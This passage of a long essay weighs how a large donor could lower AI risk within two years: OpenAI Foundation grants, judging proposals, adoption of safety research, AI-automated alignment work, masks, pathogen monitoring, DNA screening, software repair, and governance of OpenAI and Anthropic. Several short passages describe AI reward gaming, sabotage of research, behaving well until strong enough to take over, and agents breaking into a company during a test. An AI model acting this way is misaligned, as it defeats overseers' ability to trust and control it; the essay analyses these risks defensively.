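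The OpenAI Foundation spent very little until recently. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that $1 million of this went to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million, almost all of it to 208 community organisations.

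In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, though WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that it set no time frame. The following March, Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, promised at least $1 billion within a year across those two fields, jobs and community programmes. The foundation then announced these sums:

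| Purpose | Amount | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and curing diseases | $100 million | April |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | May |
| AI resilience | over $130 million, then still being finalised | soon after the jobs programme |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million | October |

Safety research gets only part of the resilience money. Zaremba divides the programme into work on engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. If each received an equal share, model safety would get about $33 million, less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving's three investigators granted for technical safety in 2025. The foundation may have split the money differently or added to it since.

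It is also unclear how much money has reached grantees. A spokesman said in October that the foundation had distributed $855 million since March, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). In December, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the tax filing, reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out some hundreds of millions. Both statements can be true, but "distributed" may include grants approved and not yet paid.

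On either account, the foundation has kept roughly to its promise of $1 billion in a year. It is less clear that it promised enough. Approving $1 billion in eight months comes to $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9% of its assets at the end of 2025. At that rate, it would take almost 17 years to spend the $25 billion it has committed, and longer if the grants for jobs and communities do not count towards that total. To finish in two years, it would have to spend about eight times as fast. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from the US rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, because it is a different kind of charity. If the rule applied, it would have to pay out over $8 billion a year.

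Critics who want the foundation to move faster argue that it could give several billion dollars at once to charities that have said they can use the money, such as GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor people. They also argue that it can afford to hire experienced staff from other foundations. It has already hired the head of its health programme from Coefficient Giving, where they oversaw more than $500 million of grants. These critics would accept some waste in exchange for speed, since keeping fraud below 10% is far easier than keeping it below 0.1%.

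Defenders of a slower pace reply that Coefficient Giving needed many years to reach $1 billion a year across all its causes. They say a newcomer cannot simply hire people with good judgement, because recognising them takes judgement too. They also fear that billions of dollars would attract fraud and mediocre research, especially in AI safety.

The critics have the better case on global health, where charities have years of results and could expand quickly, but their argument applies much less to AI risk, because safety research has no equivalent of GiveDirectly that could take billions next month. Even a foundation in a hurry would first have to build organisations that could use its money. It should be doing that now, and about $33 million for model safety would be a small start for a charity with $167 billion.

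### Telling good work from good salesmanship

A rich person without technical training may be unable to tell a promising research plan from a well-written proposal for useless work. The risk of funding useless work grows with the size of the fund, because a large sum attracts people who are mainly good at raising money.

Suppose 100 groups apply for funding and 20 of them would do good work. A non-expert donor accepts 60% of the good proposals and 40% of the bad ones, while an expert accepts 80% of the good and 10% of the bad. The donor then announces a much larger fund, and the number of bad proposals triples. The table shows what share of the accepted proposals are good.

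| Who chooses | 20 good, 80 bad | 20 good, 240 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 27% | 11% |
| Expert | 67% | 40% |

These inputs are invented, but they show that even an expert does much worse when a fund attracts weak applicants. A donor can limit this by inviting proposals privately, or by starting with small grants and giving more once a group has produced something.

The usual answer to the problem is to hire experts. The donor then has to choose the experts, which is easier because they have track records. A non-expert can ask what a grantmaker funded five years ago and what came of it, or find out whose judgement several unconnected researchers trust. The donor can also divide the money among advisers who disagree, so that no single persuasive person controls it all. This matters more with two years left than it would for a foundation with decades ahead, because there is little time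 to learn which adviser was right.

Some bad grants are unavoidable and may be worth the cost. If one in ten equal-sized grants succeeds and does twenty times as much good as it cost, the ten together still do twice as much good as they cost. But failed safety research can do more harm than failed medical research. A company may rely on a weak test and conclude that a dangerous model is safe, and some work presented as safety research mainly makes models more capable. Donors should be much stricter about these failures than about honest experiments that find nothing.

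### Will companies use the research?

Dickens, who was commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities to survey the field, argues that technical and policy research reduce risk only when companies or governments adopt the results. He estimates that work to get safety ideas adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research, and cites another estimate that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate.

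Dickens also thinks research is a poor fit for short timelines, since much of today's safety work would be most useful if transformative AI were more than 15 years away. He writes that it would be ideal to spend 10 to 20 years building a consensus on policy before campaigning for it, but that this would probably take too long. Dickens calls his figures quick estimates, spent three months on the whole survey and has no background in policy. But his broad conclusion does not depend on exact numbers, because few laws require companies to use the safety techniques that researchers invent.

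Companies adopt safety research when it suits them. Paul Christiano's work on training models with human feedback came out of alignment research, and companies took it up because it made their models far more useful to customers. This is encouraging evidence that safety research can be adopted, but it is less encouraging about safety because the work also helped start the commercial race. Companies don't have the same commercial reason to adopt a technique that makes a model safer but slower or more expensive.

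A donor could pay a company to adopt cheap measures, such as better physical security at its data centres, but could not afford to fund expensive ones. EconoTimes puts OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, so compensating OpenAI alone for a safeguard that cost a tenth of its revenue would take $5 billion a year.

Research also helps make rules possible. A legislator cannot sensibly require a test that nobody has developed, and a company that wants to slow down needs some way to tell when it can safely continue. Dickens accepts that policy research is a necessary step but complains that too little money goes to the steps after it. With two years left, a donor should favour research that a developer could use within months, and should know before paying who would adopt it and why. Lobbying for laws that compel adoption is a separate use of money.

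### Paying AI systems to do the research

If AI systems could do alignment research, a donor could fund it by renting computing power, without waiting for new researchers to be trained. This would remove much of the limit on how fast the field can spend money. METR's findings at Anthropic make this plausible, though people there still directed the research.

The share of the work that still needs people limits how much a donor can speed up safety research. If AI systems did 80% of a project instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their usual pace, the project would finish at most five times as fast. If people still had to do 5%, it could finish up to twenty times as fast. More computing power cannot raise these limits, so computing becomes the main expense only when very little human work remains. Until then, the donor also has to pay for people to choose the questions and check the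 answers.

Research results are likely to be hardest to check in alignment. A company that wants a more capable model can run a benchmark to see whether a change helped. A safety researcher may have no such measure, because the worst failures could appear only when a system is powerful enough to hide them. If an AI doing the research is rewarded for a high score, it may also find a way to raise the score without solving the problem, and a misaligned AI might sabotage the work.

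Spot checks help only partly. If 10% of a system's results are flawed, a reviewer who examines 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one bad result. The reviewer knows the system is unreliable, but not which unexamined results are wrong. Someone who relies on thousands of these results to declare a model safe needs problems whose answers people or simple programs can verify. Writing such problems is slow human work that a donor can pay for today.

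AI companies will be able to use the same systems to make their models more capable, and they have far more computing power. *OpenAI Report Card* mentions a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, which is twenty times what a donor would spend with $1 billion. The donor would also depend on the companies for access to models, and the companies may keep the most capable ones internal for months. An agreement that gives outside safety researchers early access could therefore help more than a larger computing budget.

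The systems could improve quickly, so it makes sense to prepare before they are good enough. The person who answered the $1 billion question suggested setting aside $100 million to $200 million for computing power, which they thought was unimportant at the time but liable to suddenly become very important. A donor could spend a small part of that now on engineers and trial projects, and test whether experts can tell the systems' good results from their bad ones. If the experts can, the donor can increase the computing budget within weeks.

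## Can money protect society without changing how AI is built?

Safety research lowers the risk only if a company uses it, but a donor can also pay for protections that don't need an AI company's consent, such as masks, disease monitoring and software repairs. These protect people whichever company built the attacker's model. Existing factories and laboratories can supply much of what is needed, so this work can use more money than a few thousand researchers could.

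Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that he and his colleagues now see alignment as one part of the problem. He compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safe through hydrants, building codes, circuit breakers and independent testing laboratories. He acknowledges that this took decades for electricity and millennia for fire, and that people learned from many disasters, so a donor with two years has to rely mostly on things that already exist.

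### Masks for essential workers

Vaccines and drugs usually target particular pathogens, and an attacker could choose or design one that nobody has prepared for. *The four pillars*, a plan from Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, relies instead on the fact that every pathogen has to enter the body. The lungs are the hardest route to protect because people have to keep breathing even when the air is contaminated.

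The plan's main purchase is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubbery mask with replaceable filters. A good one blocks about 99% of particles. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one that also filters exhaled air, only about one particle in 10,000 gets through both masks. The masks are meant to let essential workers keep power, water and hospitals running while everyone else stays at home.

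*The four pillars* estimates that 30 million respirators, enough for critical workers in the United States, would cost less than $500 million and could be in place by the end of 2027. That is under $17 each. *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives a typical price of $20 to $40, which would bring the total to $600 million to $1.2 billion. At that price, covering all 50 million workers whom FAS counts as essential would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. A bulk buyer might pay less, because some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for under $5, but storage and delivery would add to the cost.

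Someone has to buy the masks before the emergency. In 2022 the US national stockpile held about 540 million disposable masks, enough to give those 50 million workers one a day for less than 11 days. The Center for Health Security's *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic National Stockpile* (2025) warns that increasing the supply can take months. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* allows two to three years for a campaign to persuade one government to build a proper stockpile. A donor who buys the masks directly can skip that campaign.

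The donor still has to get the masks to the workers. FAS suggests storing them at workplaces, and each takes up about as much room as a large coffee mug. But US employers who hand out these respirators must normally run a safety programme that includes medical evaluations. Regulators have relaxed the rule in past pandemics, and FAS wants them to announce in advance when they would do so again.

### Finding a new disease early

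Masks do little good if nobody knows they need them. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it, and an airborne disease with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone noticed. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater or a nasal swab, so it can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for.

SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three. The nonprofit expects to do this within a year. If infections double every three days, a disease becomes almost 13 times as widespread in the 11 days saved. Most of the improvement comes from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better use of computers. SecureBio's laboratory has been running well below capacity because sequencing supplies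 are expensive, so more money could quickly buy more monitoring.

Protecting a whole country would take a much larger system. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, recommends sequencing 145 billion short stretches of genetic material a day from wastewater at ten major airports. SecureBio is aiming for 80 billion pairs of such stretches a week, so the RAND system would be six to 13 times as large, depending on whether a pair counts as two stretches or one. *The four pillars* estimates that a robust early version would cost less than about $100 million a year and could be running by the end of 2027. The aim is to detect a disease at least a month before most people in the world catch it. If cases double every three days, that means detecting it when about one person in a thousand has had it.

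Patel and colleagues think philanthropists might be able to pay for some of these defences. But they assume that officials will act quickly and most of the public will comply, and a donor can't buy either of these.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse to ship anything suspicious. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for Progress, free software already does the sequence check. Checking a customer costs about $14 when a person does it, and help from AI reduced this to $1.18 in one study.

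In IFP's model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% barely helps, but protection improves rapidly above 50–60%. IFP wants more than 80% to screen by 2030. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid the checks, so IFP opposes publishing a list of those that do.

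IFP argues that this uncertainty would also deter people from trying. It points to American cities where car theft fell sharply after fewer than 2% of cars were fitted with hidden trackers. The comparison is imperfect, because a habitual car thief will probably run into a tracker eventually, while someone planning a pandemic might need to succeed only once.

Few suppliers currently appear to screen orders. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary effort have failed and that governments must make screening compulsory. A donor could pay for better tools and more staff (IFP counts fewer than 50 people working on the problem full time), but this defence needs governments to act.

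### Cleaning indoor air

Air filters and ultraviolet light protect people without requiring them to do anything. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped*, a summary of research by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, estimates that germicidal ultraviolet light can reduce the airborne spread of disease by 30–75%. Far-UVC is a type of ultraviolet light that is probably safe to shine on people. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* reports that in one test it cleaned a room's air as thoroughly as replacing all of it 184 times an hour. The US public health agency recommends at least five air changes an hour for workplaces.

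Far-UVC is still expensive, and researchers need to learn more about its effects on eyes and about the ozone it creates. Founders Pledge warns that installing it quickly, before the public trusts it, could provoke a backlash.

Cleaning the air in every building would be a huge job and still would not stop the most contagious diseases. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, an older analysis, estimates that installing ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light on a mass scale would reduce the spread of a measles-like disease by 68%. A case that would otherwise infect 15 people would still infect about five. The same reduction would be barely enough to stop a disease in which each case infects three people.

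A donor could start by paying for air cleaning in vital workplaces. Patel and colleagues recommend the equivalent of 2.5 air changes an hour in all of them, and portable filters can do much of this without construction work. *The four pillars* also proposes spending $5 million to $10 million a year to find out whether people could seal and filter their own buildings within two weeks, using household or stockpiled materials. Sealed and filtered buildings would matter most against a pathogen that survives in soil and dust, because avoiding infected people would not be enough.

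### Repairing software

AI can find software flaws for defenders as well as attackers, but people still have to fix them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, faster than people could repair them. Open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, is a good place for a donor to start. Thousands of products may contain the same code, so one repair can protect all of them once users install it.

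OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a European review of 27 software projects that used models from OpenAI and other developers. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed that 95% were genuine. In a separate project, Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in a router system, and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes blocked attacks the team had already seen. OpenAI sells these tools and chose the examples, and the confirmation rate does not show how many flaws the models missed. Still, if most reports are genuine, the slow part is writing, testing and installing repairs, and a donor can pay maintainers to write and test them.

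Hospitals, utilities and local governments have to do the third, often on old equipment that they cannot easily switch off. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a $1 billion programme for such organisations on 3 September. The programme gives water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers cheaper access to OpenAI's cyber defence tools, along with training and technical support. OpenAI wants recipients to use the full amount within six months.

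Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the sum as credit against OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI has announced no cash grants as part of it. The company has not said how the money is split between discounted access and training, and The Next Web points out that it has not given a normal price to measure the discount against. The program could therefore cost OpenAI far less than $1 billion, since unused credits cost it almost nothing.

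Credits also don't pay for staff. The Next Web observes that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers". OpenAI has begun a pilot that combines its tools with hands-on help, though Help Net Security notes that it has not disclosed how many organisations are in the first group. $1 billion in cash would pay for 5,000 security engineers for a year at $200,000 each. A donor could usefully fund engineers shared by several small utilities and let OpenAI supply the software.

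OpenAI also benefits from the programme. It gains customers who may have to pay once the credits run out, and it announced the programme on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, a model it classifies as a critical cyber risk. The tools may still be useful, but a donor without shares in an AI company could help utilities compare them with competing products.

### What would be ready in two years

| Defence | Estimated cost | Ready in two years? |
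|---|---|---|
| Reusable masks for 30 million US workers | $0.5–1.2 billion | Yes, if the donor orders soon and plans delivery |
| National disease monitoring by sequencing | Under about $100 million a year | An early version, probably |
| DNA order screening | Free software, plus $1–14 per customer check | The tools, yes; 80% coverage only if governments act quickly |
| Portable air filters in vital workplaces | Depends on the number of sites | Many sites |
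| Cleaner air in all US commercial buildings | Far more than for vital workplaces alone | No |
| Repairs to widely used open-source software | Depends on the number of flaws | Many repairs, though new flaws will keep appearing |
| Secure hospitals, utilities and local governments | Mostly the cost of staff | Some; old equipment will take longer |

*The four pillars* estimates that masks, early detection and building protection would cost less than $1 billion in total, so one billionaire could pay for a large part of the US programme. IFP is less optimistic about speed. It expects protective equipment and vaccines to take years to develop and deploy, and notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for enough Covid-19 vaccine. The two views conflict less if the donor sets a narrow goal, because supplying an existing mask to 30 million workers in one country is much easier than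 protecting billions of people with something new.

### Against a system more capable than its defenders

These defences work best against misuse by people and against accidents that stay limited. They would do much less against an AI system more capable than the people and software trying to stop it. A mask blocks particles however cleverly they were designed, but such a system could choose an attack that masks do not affect. It could also find software flaws that every defender had missed, or persuade people to let it in. The defences also would not stop a company's leaders from using obedient AI to seize power.

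Society usually becomes more resilient by learning from failures, as it did with fire and electricity. But Todd calls losing control of a sufficiently powerful AI a mistake that "can only be made once". Defenders can use AI too, which he thinks may be the only way to respond fast enough. If the most capable system is the attacker, however, defenders would have to rely on weaker models or on copies of the attacker that they could not trust.

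How much a donor should spend on defence depends on how much of the danger they think comes from human attackers. Suppose they put the risk of catastrophe over two years at 10%, with two percentage points from pandemics and cyberattacks launched by people. Defences that halved this part would remove one point. Safety research would have to cut the remaining eight points by an eighth to do as much good. If human attackers accounted for only half a point, the same defences would remove a quarter of a point.

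That calculation assumes defences wouldn't reduce the risk of AI takeover, which may be too pessimistic. The first systems to cause serious harm will probably be weaker than later ones, and so easier to defend against. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although they were far from able to overpower humanity. Better security could stop a system like that from stealing money or copying itself to other computers, and a failed attack could give people enough warning to slow development. But a misaligned system might avoid giving that warning by behaving well until it was strong enough to win.

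The reply also depends on how long AI stays at a level human defenders can handle. If Erdil is right that AI will not improve itself rapidly, better security could be useful for years. In Kokotajlo's faster scenario, that might be only months.

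## Can an owner, investor or founder steer an AI company?

Masks and software repairs do not stop a company from building an AI system that could get past them, so a rich person might try to buy a say in what the company builds. But many shares carry few or no votes, and even people with full legal control of an AI company have failed to get their way.

### What each kind of owner can compel

A founder has the most freedom at the start, because they choose the company's legal form, write its charter, appoint the first directors and hire the first staff. Investors who arrive later must accept these choices or negotiate changes. Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This status offers little protection if the owners can drop it. Musk's xAI gave it up after about a year (Gadinis 2026).

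An early investor can set conditions before investing, such as a veto over a sale of the company or a right to see its accounts. Afterwards they can enforce those conditions and vote their shares, but they can only ask for anything else. Each later funding round usually shrinks their share of the votes. Some investors never have a vote. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX, for example, put $500 million into Anthropic and received non-voting shares.

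A board member can see internal documents and vote on the largest decisions. A majority of the directors can dismiss the chief executive, but a director who disagrees with the rest can only argue or resign in protest.

Shares with extra votes let founders keep control after they have sold most of the company. Whoever holds a majority of the votes can normally choose the directors and block a takeover, but the directors still have legal duties to the company and its other shareholders.

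A purpose trust holds special shares that let it elect directors who will protect the company's mission. It can replace those directors if they neglect the mission, but it cannot order the staff to stop a training run.

Once a company lists on a stock market, its shareholders can propose resolutions at the annual meeting. In the United States a resolution is usually only a request to the board, so the directors may ignore it even if it passes. Shareholder activists at Meta identified a real problem with children's safety but could not make the company fix it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta resisted them for years when they raised the issue at its meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over it.

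### OpenAI from its founding to November 2023

Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. A nonprofit has no shareholders who might press it to put profit ahead of safety. The founders hoped that a nonprofit lab could reach the frontier of AI and use its position for everyone's benefit.

Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, which gave him no shares, and left in 2018. Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that, according to the company, he had pushed for a for-profit arm that could compete with Google, tried to gain control of it, and left when he failed. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at 100 times their money. Musk later sued over the company's change of structure, but a court rejected the lawsuit because he had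 filed it too late.

The plan assumed that a nonprofit could afford to stay at the frontier. Once OpenAI needed outside investors, it had to compete for customers like any other company. The attempt to counter one leading developer helped create three more: OpenAI itself; Anthropic, which seven OpenAI staff left to start in 2020; and xAI, which Musk founded in 2023.

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the business, and no investor could remove them. In November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Concerns about safety reportedly played a part. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

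The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for the company without him. Microsoft had no vote on the board but had great influence because it could offer the staff jobs and computing power. Many employees also held a financial stake in the business. A board that wanted to dismiss its chief executive today would need a successor the researchers would follow and evidence it could show them on the first day.

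In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026), both at Harvard, argue that mission-minded directors may do too much for their mission, harming both it and the investors. Most critics of such directors expect them to give in to investors instead. At OpenAI, Altman kept his job, the directors lost theirs, and several of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left.

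Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced they would stop sales in Israel by not renewing a local company's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. It then gave the local company everything needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

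Two failures are weak evidence about what such directors usually achieve, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had worked for about twenty years before it broke down. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. At OpenAI, some of the researchers might have left even if the board had done nothing. Still, the case shows that a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive can give it little power if the staff prefer the chief executive.

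### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic now

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions OpenAI accepted.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board through a single share. Founder LLC, a separate company, holds another single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast those votes.

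| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The Foundation chooses all of them and can remove them | The Trust chooses four of seven; the founders have the deciding votes on the other three |
| Can the mission's guardians halt a release? | Yes, through the Foundation's safety committee | Only by replacing directors |
| What may directors consider when they decide on safety? | Only the mission | The mission, shareholders' profits and the people affected |

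The OpenAI Foundation has the stronger formal oversight powers. Its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair can attend all of the company's board meetings but cannot be a board member.

The Foundation is much less independent than these powers suggest. OpenAI had to appoint only two Foundation directors who did not also sit on the company's board. The nine directors who sit on both boards would have to overrule decisions they had helped make. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

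The conditions could also change. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, without setting a date for it. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to relax the structure if investors disliked it. OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance, so officials would at least have a chance to object.

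NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. The Trust would have to find directors willing to dismiss him, and they would risk a staff revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced. Amodei alone does not control the founders' votes, because any four of the seven founders can outvote the other three. The founders' special share starts to lose its power once only two founders or their successors remain.

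Investors may also be able to abolish the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who designed the Trust, describes an override by a supermajority of stockholders, with a threshold that rises over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders opposed. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the charter, found that the company could not strip the Trust of its powers while the Trust held its special share. This protection and the stockholder override could both exist if the charter binds the company but a separate agreement lets stockholders act.

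Fried and Reiter consider the override a strength because the trustees will avoid extreme steps that might get them removed. They admit that it also makes the trustees less able to protect the mission. It is unclear from press accounts of the listing whether the override survives in its old form. If it does, and if the founders' 50.1% counts towards it, investors could no longer use it without the founders' consent. The Trust would then be safer from investors but more dependent on the founders, whom it is supposed to oversee.

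### Investing early and giving away the profits

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. He says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known AI founders can raise money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly. The last point applies the reasoning behind mission hedging to start-ups.

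This policy does not depend on influence over the companies. When Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's early investors lost their votes along with their shares, but they kept the proceeds. An investor who mainly wanted to steer DeepMind would have had much less reason to welcome the sale.

The policy depends on being able to sell. Tallinn concedes that this is a big constraint on his giving, and that investing in start-ups and redistributing the money does not work too well if timelines are very short. Anthropic took more than five years from its founding to reach the stock market. A donor who expects the deadline within two years would probably never get to spend the proceeds of such an investment.

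The listing changes Tallinn's position, though early shareholders often have to wait some months before they can sell. The policy still wouldn't work for someone starting now with a new company, because they would have to wait as Tallinn did. A new investor could buy Anthropic's listed shares and sell them within days, but would pay a much higher price than early investors did. For those shares to rise tenfold, the company would have to be worth $15 trillion.

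Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. The concern about signaling approval also made Tallinn hesitate before he invested. One critic suggested that investors like him publish their doubts about a company before investing, so that people considering a job there would know what to watch for. An investor would lose very little by doing this, unless the company refused the money because of it.

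### Did careful founders and investors speed up the race?

The main objection to founding or funding a careful AI company is that it adds a competitor to the race. Musk and others founded OpenAI to counter Google, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave other developers a reason to hurry. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) dates the rush to make money from AI to that release. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI within months, and Anthropic also raised large sums.

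Critics make a similar charge against Anthropic. They say its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward, and that it later released models that did. METR's findings about Anthropic's acceleration make it hard to describe the company as a cautious follower.

Tallinn replies that his money was replaceable. He thinks venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation, if he and Dustin Moskovitz had not. In his view, the founders did not want such investors to have much say in their early strategy. If a venture fund would have supplied the same money three months later, Tallinn sped the company up by about three months, and he is not responsible for everything it has done since. He accepts that safety-minded backers may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

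But if a company can easily replace an investor's money, it can also ignore the investor's wishes. Tallinn's reply therefore weakens the claim that he gained influence about as much as it weakens the claim that he did harm. The remaining difference is that he gives away the profit, which a venture fund would mostly have kept. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so the total donated could eventually be very large, though it may arrive late and may favour research that suits Anthropic.

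The founders are much harder to replace than the money, because few people in 2021 could have led a company to the frontier. The charge that they sped up AI is therefore stronger against them than against their investors. They also have a better reply, which is that a careful company at the frontier can set standards for the others. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual cyber skills, and chose not to build image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety.

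Fried and Reiter doubt that this sort of restraint does society much good while only one or two companies have mission guardians, because rivals will take the business a careful company gives up. This is a good reason not to count the missing image generators as a benefit, since customers can get them elsewhere. It applies less to practices that rivals can easily copy, such as letting outsiders examine a company's internal data, as Anthropic did with METR.

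Better evidence could settle some of this. The offers that Anthropic's founders turned down in 2021 would show how easily other investors could have replaced the early money, and its first employees could say whether they would have joined a company backed by ordinary venture funds. Planning documents from Google and OpenAI might show whether the companies released models earlier or spent more because of Anthropic. If they would have moved just as fast without it, the argument that Anthropic sped up AI development is weak.

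The claim about standards needs a different test. The evidence would have to show that rivals adopted a safety practice soon after Anthropic did, for reasons other than a new law or an accident, and kept it when it became expensive. A comparison with similar practices that Anthropic did not introduce would also help. If rivals adopted both kinds at the same rate, Anthropic's example probably made little difference.

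On present evidence, the founding of OpenAI probably sped up the race, because ChatGPT visibly drew in money and competitors. Its nonprofit control was supposed to make up for this, but failed when the board tried to use it in 2023. Anthropic's effect is harder to judge. Tallinn says it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest, but he accepts that the difference may not be visible yet.

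### What $1 billion or $10 billion would buy now

$1 billion buys 0.1% of a company worth $1 trillion, and $10 billion buys 1%. At Anthropic's value when it listed, the same sums would buy about 0.07% and 0.7%.

An outside investor's share of the votes would be smaller than their share of the stock. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Amodei holds 3.2% of the class of shares that the public can buy, but this gives him only 1.6% of the votes. An outsider who owned 1% of that class would therefore have about 0.5% of the votes, and no vote in electing the Trust's four directors. The founders could still outvote someone who bought every share in the class, by 50.1% to 49.9%.

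Outside investors in OpenAI have even less say over its board. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* (2025) reports that Microsoft received a 27% stake when OpenAI restructured. If OpenAI were valued at $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $270 billion, or 27 times a $10 billion investment, but the Foundation alone appoints the directors.

A large investor could try to attach conditions to new money, such as outside audits. This would work only if the company had trouble finding the money elsewhere. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. An investor with $10 billion would have supplied 8% of that, so the company could probably have refused the conditions and raised the money elsewhere. Several investors making the same demand together would have a better chance.

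Founding a rival to these companies looks even less promising for someone who expects transformative AI within two years. The founder would have to hire researchers, get computing power and catch up with companies that can raise more than ten times as much in a single round. Taking outside money would expose the new company to the same pressure that changed OpenAI, and if it succeeded, it would be another competitor. A founder could control a smaller company that sells security or testing tools, but that would not give them a say over what the frontier companies build.

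For most people starting now, buying shares in a frontier AI company can make money for other projects but is a poor way to steer the company. The exception is someone who can become a director or trustee, which need not take a large investment. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is Anthropic's lead independent director but holds only 9,410 of its shares, while each founder has more than 200 million.

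## What can the head of an AI company do alone, and what needs rivals to agree?

The chief executive of a frontier AI company can delay a release, halt a training run, move staff and computing power to safety work, let in outside evaluators and publish what has gone wrong. An investor with $10 billion could not buy these decisions. None of them needs a rival's consent, though the board could object. Slowing the whole field requires rivals to agree, because customers and researchers can otherwise go to another company.

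### What a chief executive can order

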